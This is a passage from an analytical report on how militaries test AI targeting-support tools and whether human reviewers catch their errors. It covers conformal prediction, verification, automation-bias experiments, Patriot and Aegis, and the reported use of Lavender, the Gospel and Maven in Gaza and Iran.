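Conformal prediction lets a tool give several possible answers when the answer is uncertain, and guarantees how often the right one will be among them. Suppose a tool assigns a probability to each type of vehicle that an image might show. Testers take 99 labelled images that developers did not use in training. For each image, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the tool assigned to the right answer. They take the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. From then on, the tool lists every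 vehicle type with a probability of at least 0.3. One image might produce "tank" and another "tank or bulldozer".

The list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The reason is that the next image's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking of old and new scores together, and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off. In general, with n test cases and an accepted error rate α, testers take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

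P(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this probability "coverage". The guarantee requires no knowledge of how the tool works and holds even for a poor tool, although a poor tool tends to produce long, unhelpful lists.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition, but cases from a new district or an enemy who has changed tactics generally don't. If testers had calibrated the radar software on familiar scenes, the guarantee would not have covered the new ones.

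Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average across groups. If nine civilians in ten belong to the majority, a tool that covers 95% of the majority and only 45% of the minority still reaches 90% overall. Testers can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each group, but they need to know who belongs to which group and have enough cases from each. With 100 cases from a group and a target of 90%, the group's actual coverage could easily be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

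A commander could also misread the guarantee. The tool in the invented district gives each person one label, so its coverage equals its accuracy, about 95%, even though most of the people it flags are civilians. Coverage includes all the civilians who are easy to classify, but the commander needs to know how accurate the labels are for the few people on the target list.

### What a proof can cover

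Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range. Suppose one unit in a neural network calculates 2a − b and replaces any negative result with zero. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Verification software calculates such limits layer by layer through the network. Suppose the input range covers small variations of an image of a truck. If the lowest possible score for "truck" is higher than the highest possible score for "tank", no input in that range can make the network mistake the truck for a tank.

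The limits tend to get looser with each layer, so this method may fail to prove a claim that is true. Exact methods consider two cases separately for each unit, one where its result is zero and one where it is positive. For 300 units, that could mean 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although good software can rule out most of them in large groups.

In 2017, researchers proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about that size. By 2022, the field's annual competition included an image network with about 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. The proofs attempted for it covered only narrow changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel value. As of 2026, there seems to be no published proof that covers a large language model's military advice across the range of questions staff might ask.

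The main obstacle is defining what to prove, and more computing power would not remove it. Nobody can write "this person is a civilian" as a mathematical condition on pixels, the way they can write "no pixel changes in brightness by more than 2%." If a network mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher, software may correctly prove that small changes in brightness won't alter the mistake.

Narrower proofs can still be useful. For a small scoring network, developers may be able to prove that changing a person's recorded ethnicity never changes the score, though other details could still act as proxies for it. They can also verify the ordinary software around a model, and could prove, for example, that no name can enter the target list without a logged approval, whatever the model produces. That proof would hold only if the hardware works and the developers described the rule correctly. It would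 not show that the person who approved the name had looked at the evidence.

### New models within 30 days

The United States wants to deploy new models much faster. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, told CDAO to have the latest models deployed within 30 days of their public release. Deployment at that speed is to be a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law.

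The strategy argues that military AI is a race, that forces can't rely on models that are months or years old, and that operators' feedback should lead to improvements within days. A long test is not automatically the cautious choice, because staff keep using the older model in the meantime. If a new model would cut the error rate from 4% to 2% and staff ask 1,000 questions a month, waiting five extra months would lead to 100 additional errors.

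However, this calculation assumes that the new model is better at the task, which the test is meant to check. A model can improve on average while getting worse in one dialect. The strategy also calls for rapid changes "where failure accelerates learning and improvement". That may be sensible for software that summarises documents, but a failure in targeting may kill someone.

Some of the current delay has little to do with testing. Courtney reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks. When one service has tested a model, the others give the results no formal weight, even for a similar use. Courtney proposes a 72-hour automated check for chatbots and other office tools, a 15-day review for tools such as intelligence aids, and the full process for targeting systems. Matching the effort to the risk makes sense,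 but a tool that ranks people by suspicion could qualify for the 15-day review as an intelligence aid even though its output ends up on a target list.

Thirty days can be enough for some tests, since a computer can run 3,000 prepared cases in an afternoon. Collecting those cases, attacking the model and watching officers use it take longer, so a force would have to do much of the preparation before the model was released.

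### What carries over to an updated model?

Suppliers may replace a model several times a year. Some evidence about the old version stays useful, but the test results are for software the force no longer uses.

| Evidence about the old version | Value after the update |
|---|---|
| Test cases and their answers | Reusable if the developer has not trained the new version on them |
| Error rates, overall and by group | Testers must measure them again |
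| Conformal cut-off | Testers must recalculate it, but can use the same cases |
| Proofs about the network | They no longer apply, so developers must redo them |
| Known attacks | Reusable as tests, but the new version may have other weaknesses |
| Proofs about the surrounding software | Still valid if that software and its assumptions are unchanged |

The Pentagon's testing manual, as Courtney describes it, requires test data independent of the contractor's training data. Independence gets harder to ensure each time testers reuse the same cases, because a contractor that learns the cases can train its next version to pass them.

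Testers can save effort by comparing the two versions directly. For a tool that gives one label per case, the new version can be wrong where the old one was right only if the two disagree. Therefore

new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement.

Testers can count disagreements between the two versions without knowing the right answers, so they can use thousands of recent cases that nobody has labelled. If the versions agree on all of 3,000 independent cases, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of disagreement is below 0.1%. If they have also shown, with 95% confidence, that one version fails less than 1% of the time, they can be at least 90% confident that the other fails less than 1.1% of the time. The combined confidence is lower because either limit could be wrong. If the versions disagree on 60 cases, analysts need to check only those 60 to see which version did better.

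This comparison works best for small updates. A new flagship model may disagree with its predecessor too often for the comparison to save much work, and two written plans can differ in wording without differing in quality. The old limit must also have been measured under the same conditions as the new cases. Small groups remain a problem because agreement on 60 minority cases is still consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 5% for that group.

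### Who checks the tests?

Suppliers and programme managers benefit when testing finds no problems, so an independent body needs to check how they got that result. In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major weapon systems under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of failures, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

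The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) requests $112.4 million for the office's account in 2027, two-thirds less than the $336.1 million enacted for 2026. Funding for live-fire tests, which examine how weapons and vehicles withstand real damage, would fall from $108.1 million to $11 million. The document requests nothing for the test activities and analyses budget line, which received $76.5 million in 2026.

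Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered a reorganisation in May 2025 that shrank the office, arguing that its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts might speed up delivery but feared the loss of independent oversight.

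*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) attributes a higher starting figure, 126, to the same audit. The testing office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

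New AI systems may not be on the list. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route for buying equipment. Staff told GAO that the armed services might use this route to avoid some tests.

Outsiders can also see less of the results. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help an enemy. But outsiders can't judge a claim of success without knowing the number of trials, the conditions and the failures.

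Congress seems to want the office to do more. A defence law signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. A Senate committee has also proposed that the office ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work against "adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such tests require skilled people to play the enemy, and to do so again after each significant update. With a third of its former budget, the office would probably have to test fewer systems or examine each one less closely.

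## Do people catch the machine's mistakes when they must approve its advice?

Testing misses some errors, and armed forces rely on people to catch them. HCSS observes that errors in decision support often seem unimportant because people assume human oversight will correct them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who approve each decision ("in the loop"), people who watch a system and step in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"), and people who set its goals and review its overall results ("over the loop"). An analyst who passes or rejects each target nomination is in the loop. To catch mistakes, the analyst needs time to examine the evidence, information that did not come from the machine, and the skill to interpret both. The analyst must also be able to refuse a nomination without being penalized, which is impossible if the unit judges analysts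 by how many targets they pass.

Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a human in the loop are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. A targeting analyst makes such judgements all day. As an illustration, Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. If a proper check takes two hours, 50 targets require 100 hours, but two analysts on ten-hour shifts would have 20 hours between them, or 24 minutes per target. Accounts differ on how long reviewers had in Gaza and Iran, but any force that nominates targets faster without adding reviewers will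 have less time to check each one.

Forces may even cut the number of people involved. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 presumably moved information around, but some might have noticed a mistake while doing so.

### Ten wrong recommendations in a hundred

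Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones, they stop three and approve seven. The more good recommendations they also reject, the less their review improves the approved list.

| Reviewers reject | Wrong ones approved | Right ones approved | Share of approved list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 30% of wrong ones, no right ones | 7 | 90 | 7% |
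| 30% of wrong ones, 20% of right ones | 7 | 72 | 9% |
| 30% of wrong ones, 30% of right ones | 7 | 63 | 10% |
| 30% of wrong ones, 50% of right ones | 7 | 45 | 13% |

Review makes the approved list more reliable only if reviewers reject a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones. If ten recommendations are wrong, reviewers who reject 30% of both kinds prevent three wrongful attacks, but the force could prevent as many, on average, by discarding 30% of the list at random.

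Now suppose all ten errors come from an outdated database that lists buildings as arms depots even though the armed group left them years ago. Reviewers who check the same database find the same entries and catch almost none of the errors. A recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street could reveal most of them.

The general rule is

P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the machine is wrong).

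Suppose a machine misjudges ten of 100 buildings, and reviewers working alone would also misjudge ten. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, they will miss only about one of its ten errors, but if they misjudge the same buildings, they will miss all ten. The reviewers are 90% accurate in both cases, so whether their review is useful depends on how independent their errors are from the machine's, not on their accuracy alone.

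### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias makes a reviewer's errors less independent of the machine's. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In one of its examples, which involves no AI, a faulty accounting system showed money missing from UK Post Office branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of the people running the branches were thieves than that the software was faulty, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of them.

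Approving recommendations one by one gives a reviewer a chance to prevent errors of commission but does little to prevent errors of omission. An analyst approving an attack on a building sees the evidence for that building, but nothing on the screen prompts the analyst to ask about a family next door whom the software failed to count.

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable than one's own judgement. It can be just as deadly if the machine has correctly identified someone as a civilian and the operator rejects that identification.

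Anchoring is a more general habit of staying close to the first number or option people see. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which AI highlights a single building while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander may still refuse, but is now deciding about that building instead of comparing several courses of action. Anchoring can also pass on a machine's bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people saw a risk score before deciding. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased racial disparities.

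### What have experiments measured?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task, which involved 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then classified ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

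People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they chose at random whether the advice was right, and the rates include changes for better and for worse. The rates therefore measure how much people relied on the advice, not how many of its mistakes they caught.

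*What is Human in Judgment?* did measure how often people switched to the AI's wrong advice. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, performed the same task, and the experimenters compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to the wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

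The 45% of trials in which both groups "rejected correct advice" is probably too high as a measure of aversion. The experimenters counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The number of trials they analysed is almost exactly the number of times anyone received AI advice on an easier picture, so it appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as averse. The same counting may make the 8% too low as a measure of how often wrong advice leads a cadet to abandon a right answer, because some cadets were wrong to begin with.

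The advice in this experiment was also wrong about half the time, far more often than advice from any tool a force would knowingly use. An earlier review that the experimenters cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. Analysts might therefore catch a smaller share of a good tool's mistakes than the cadets caught here.

An Australian team tested trainee officers who could see the target for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports two rounds of trials in 2024, with 54 and then 27 trainees. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues and watched 12 short films in which a stranger appeared, carrying, for example, a rifle or a camera. Some films had labels imitating AI output, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no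 significant difference to whether trainees shot the right people. The team then blurred the films so that the labels would matter more, but again found no significant effect. In the blurred films with the rifle or camera, trainees decided correctly 72% of the time with wrong labels, 69% with correct labels and 67% with none.

So neither the wrong labels nor the correct ones had a measurable effect, although a group of 27 is too small to rule out a moderate one. Most trainees also felt sure of their decision when it was wrong. The result may not apply to an analyst who sees only a score based on phone records and can't look at the person.

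The largest trial with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested 2,015 Israeli personnel on a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found no automation bias. He argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim that people rubber-stamp the machine's advice so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence, though he adds that his is a single study with clear limitations.

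The study gives good reason not to assume that soldiers trust whatever a computer tells them, but it doesn't settle whether they catch its mistakes. A difference in approval rates shows which source people prefer, but an officer who distrusts software in general may still fail to tell its bad recommendations from its good ones. Participants in an experiment also don't face the pressure of a commander waiting for an answer or a backlog of nominations.

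Civilian studies measure more directly whether people catch errors, and their results conflict. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost by following its bad advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong. This is discouraging because many proposals for human oversight would send people exactly those cases where the machine has low confidence.

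*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. There are few studies of experienced officers, and they don't always test performance. For instance, in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI. Nobody seems to have published the share of wrong target nominations that working analysts catch, so the 30% in the example above could be far too high or too low.

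### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, provide evidence from combat. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire with or without a person's approval. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the two services have used much the same technology in very different ways.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time. Critics later said that crews were trained with rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice misidentified coalition aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track,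 so requiring human approval for every shot would not have prevented them.

The Navy gives its crews a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported it as military and descending.

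The evidence is too thin to conclude that the Army taught its crews to trust the machine too much and the Navy taught its crews to trust it too little. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it does not show what that crew had learned. Its instructions were also to assume that an aircraft was hostile if time was short and sailors received no correct reply, which is not a cautious rule. No one has published how often crews of either system rightly overruled it. Still, the two cases show that moving authority from the machine to the crew does not by itself make a force safe. In its 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the friendly-fire incidents on a series of human and technical failures, including displays and procedures that did not suit the mission.

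### Which remedies work?

Most governments turn first to training. The cadets' results are encouraging, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets also volunteered for the study, and they got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public. The cadets still did better than the public after the experimenters adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Something about the cadets other than their lessons about AI may therefore explain their results. A short course might even backfire if it turns people who know nothing about AI into people who know a little, the group that relied on it most in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. More thorough knowledge seems to help. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's corrections rose from about 50% to nearly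 70% as their AI background increased.

Software can also show how uncertain it is. The closest military evidence comes from an experiment in which cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). The public barely reacted to this information. Cadets would probably pay attention to an accurate warning, too. But the well-tested source in the experiment was no more likely to be right, so the cadets' additional trust was misplaced. A confidence display would mislead analysts in the same way if the software, like one Air Force program, was 90% confident but right only a quarter of the time.

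In the Israeli study, participants who received more detailed explanations became as willing to approve strikes based on the software as strikes based on human intelligence. This is an improvement only if the software's recommendations are good, since making people more willing to approve wrong ones does harm. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An explanation is more likely to expose an error if it includes something the analyst can check, such as the date of the latest photograph.

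Having people decide before they see the advice is better supported. In the complementarity study, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same lopsided pattern. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which features that forced people to think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance. Users liked these features less than easier ones, so staff in a busy headquarters may be tempted to turn them off. Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer first. This may partly explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice so well, but neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first. Independent judgements take time, so a force could require them for a random sample of nominations and for all those that put many civilians at risk.

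No published trial appears to have measured how planted errors or second reviewers affect target approval. Planted errors are false nominations that supervisors mix in with the real ones, much as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Their main benefit is that supervisors could measure the share of errors analysts catch. If analysts catch six of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to between 21% and 40%. Supervisors would need a foolproof way to remove the false nominations before anyone acted on them. They also can't plant kinds of errors they don't know about, such as a building whose change of use nobody has recorded.

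A second reviewer who independently catches 30% of the remaining errors would reduce the seven in the example to about five, and a third would reduce them to between three and four. These gains shrink if the second reviewer knows that a colleague has already approved the target, and they disappear if all the reviewers use the same outdated database. On the Vincennes, several people were under the same stress and expected an attack. A force that can afford one more check should therefore add a new source of information before it adds another person to look at the same screen.

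### How precisely should rules define human control?

States agree that automation bias is a problem but have committed to little. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says states should train personnel to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate it "as much as possible". Neither document specifies how many mistakes reviewers should catch.

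*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) calls for practical guidance and training to ensure a high level of human judgement. It also proposes international rules to protect the human role, either through legally binding norms or through standards that develop from the bottom up. The case for precise rules is strongest when operations speed up. If a rule requires only "appropriate" judgement, a headquarters can cut the time for each target from an hour to ten minutes and then to one, without a clear point at which it broke the rule.

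*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out one proposed definition of meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons ("tracking"), and it must be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it ("tracing"). An analyst who approves a score without knowing what it is based on fails the second condition, even if the form records their approval. The definition does not specify how much the analyst has to understand.

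Supporters of a flexible standard reply, as American diplomats did in 2016, that no single rule fits every weapon. HCSS, although worried about decision support, asks for "context-appropriate human judgment", and the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". An analyst could also satisfy a fixed minimum review time without thinking, by waiting ten minutes and then pressing the button. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger is how people use and over-rely on machines, rather than autonomy itself. If so, a rule that only requires a person to be present does not address the main danger.

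Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have considered a different kind of precise rule that would limit the damage even if reviewers miss errors. The law could presume that a strike based on decision support is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that states would struggle to define a high-value target, and that the rule might encourage a defender to hide more of its forces among civilians.

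It makes sense to be flexible about how long a review takes, but much less so about how independent it is. For every target on a list prepared in advance, states could require a reviewer to consult at least one source the software did not use. They could also require each unit to measure regularly how many planted errors its reviewers catch. An outsider with access to the records could check both. A Patriot crew with seconds to act could not consult another source. For such systems, the careful review has to come earlier, when commanders decide which mode to use, where friendly aircraft will fly and what the system may treat as hostile.

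## What do the wars in Gaza and Iran show?

Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, are the best-documented cases of large-scale targeting support. The American and NATO principles do not bind Israel, but they offer a common standard for judging both cases. Most of the detail comes from unnamed officers and officials, and neither military has published the records that would confirm or refute their accounts.

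### Lavender and the Gospel

According to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli military used an AI tool called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets in Gaza, and another called Lavender to mark people as targets. Abraham published two investigations in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *Lavender* (2024) drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting.

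The military has confirmed that it uses the Gospel, but not exactly which data goes into it. In November 2023 it said that the system automatically extracts intelligence and makes recommendations to an analyst, and that the goal was for the machine's recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. As with SKYNET, this agreement would be weak evidence of accuracy.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said before the war that people used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. That figure measures output, not accuracy. Nobody has published an error rate or an average review time for the Gospel. One of Abraham's sources said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

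Lavender reportedly used mass-surveillance data to give almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Some of the best-known figures about it are better supported than others.

| Claim | Who made it | Official answer or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Abraham's sources | The military says Lavender is not a list of people approved for attack |
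| About 10% of those marked were errors | Abraham's sources, citing an internal check | The military has not published any such check |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One officer | The military says analysts must examine every target independently |
| Killing up to 15 or 20 civilians was acceptable for one junior militant | Two officers | The New York Times separately reported a limit of 20 |
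| Killing more than 100 was acceptable for some senior commanders | Abraham's sources | The military says it weighs expected harm against military advantage for each target |

The limit of 20 has the strongest support. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, described an order of 7 October 2023 that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in one strike. The limit in earlier Gaza wars was usually far lower, and often zero. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces still followed the law.

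The 10% figure is harder to interpret. Abraham's sources said staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender about two weeks into the war, and that the military approved wide use of the system after finding that 90% had been marked correctly. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 14%. But the staff reportedly checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government. A police officer could count as correctly marked and still be a civilian under the law. The check also compared Lavender with other intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes.

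If the 10% was right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were errors. Abraham's sources said these errors often involved police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. The bias principle covers this kind of uneven error, although nobody has published error rates for each group.

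The war may also have made Lavender less accurate. A 2021 book by the head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit proposed treating changing phones every few months and moving house often as signs of militancy. After the war drove most of Gaza's residents from their homes, both signs would have fitted many civilians. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used these signs.

The officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each target said the main purpose was to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check would remove women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but none of the civilian men it had marked. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

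Another reported tool, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person arrived home. One officer told Abraham that forces had often bombed a house when the target was not there. So the family inside could die because the location information was out of date, even if Lavender had identified the target correctly.

Command policy may have put more civilians at risk than Lavender's errors did. Suppose a force carries out 100 attacks, each on a person Lavender marked as a junior militant, and ten of those people were marked in error. The reported limit of 15 to 20 civilians per attack would allow 1,500 to 2,000 other civilian deaths. Many attacks would kill far fewer civilians than the limit allows, but the limit would be the same even if Lavender made no errors.

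The Israeli military told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which contradicts Abraham's description of a system that scores people. The two accounts of how officers reviewed targets could both be true, because written procedures may require an independent check that officers under pressure complete in 20 seconds.

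On governability, Abraham's sources described a system that commanders could easily control by moving the threshold to get more names or fewer, and there is no sign that Lavender ever failed to follow a command. But the sources also said that officers did not have to examine why Lavender had marked someone, and that, to save time, the military stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior militants. Without those checks, the military would rarely have known when to switch Lavender off.

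### Maven in Iran

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System within 24 hours of the first attack on Iran. After a month the total was 13,000. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, reports that Maven supported almost all American strikes.

The software company Palantir makes this version of Maven, which does far more than detect vehicles in drone video. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each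 target and proposed how to attack it, including which munition to use. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", but neither he nor Stanley gave an error rate.

The role of the language models connected to Maven is less clear. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. A source close to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, told Channel 4 News that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists (*Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*). Claude may not have been the only such model, since the government said in a federal lawsuit that it had used Elon Musk's AI to enable strikes on Iran, as Akram-Boshar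 (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*.

### How much time did each target get?

A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds on average, but approving each target may have taken longer because several teams could work at once. With 20 teams working around the clock, each target could get about 29 minutes. The number of teams is not public, and neither is the number of targets that staff had prepared before the war.

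| Teams working around the clock | Targets to check that day | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| 83 | 1,000 | about 2 hours |
| 20 | 200, with the other 800 already checked | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The published total is therefore compatible with either a hasty review or a fairly thorough one. The reviewers would have had less time than the table suggests if they also examined targets they rejected, or if most of the attacks came in the first few hours. The average pace later fell. At 13,000 targets in a month, 20 teams would have had over an hour per target.

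Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. That is a reasonable concern, but Feldstein gave no measured times. Preparing files before the war gives reviewers more time only if somebody keeps the files current. A team that spent two hours studying a building ten years ago may have reached a conclusion that is no longer correct.

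### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes the most detailed count of the dead, which identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff. Other counts range from 156 to at least 175.

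The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images analysed for a story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The evidence that the site was no longer purely military was therefore about a decade old, and some of it was publicly available online.

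There is strong evidence that American forces hit the school, though the Trump administration has not formally accepted responsibility. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by 5 March an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged on 10 March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

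Outdated intelligence is the most widely accepted explanation for the strike. The New York Times reported in March that the military had relied on old targeting data, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the military had not taken all feasible precautions. An American official later told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and may have involved several layers of missteps. However, the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed this explanation, and several of these accounts may depend on the same few officials, so they may not confirm it independently.

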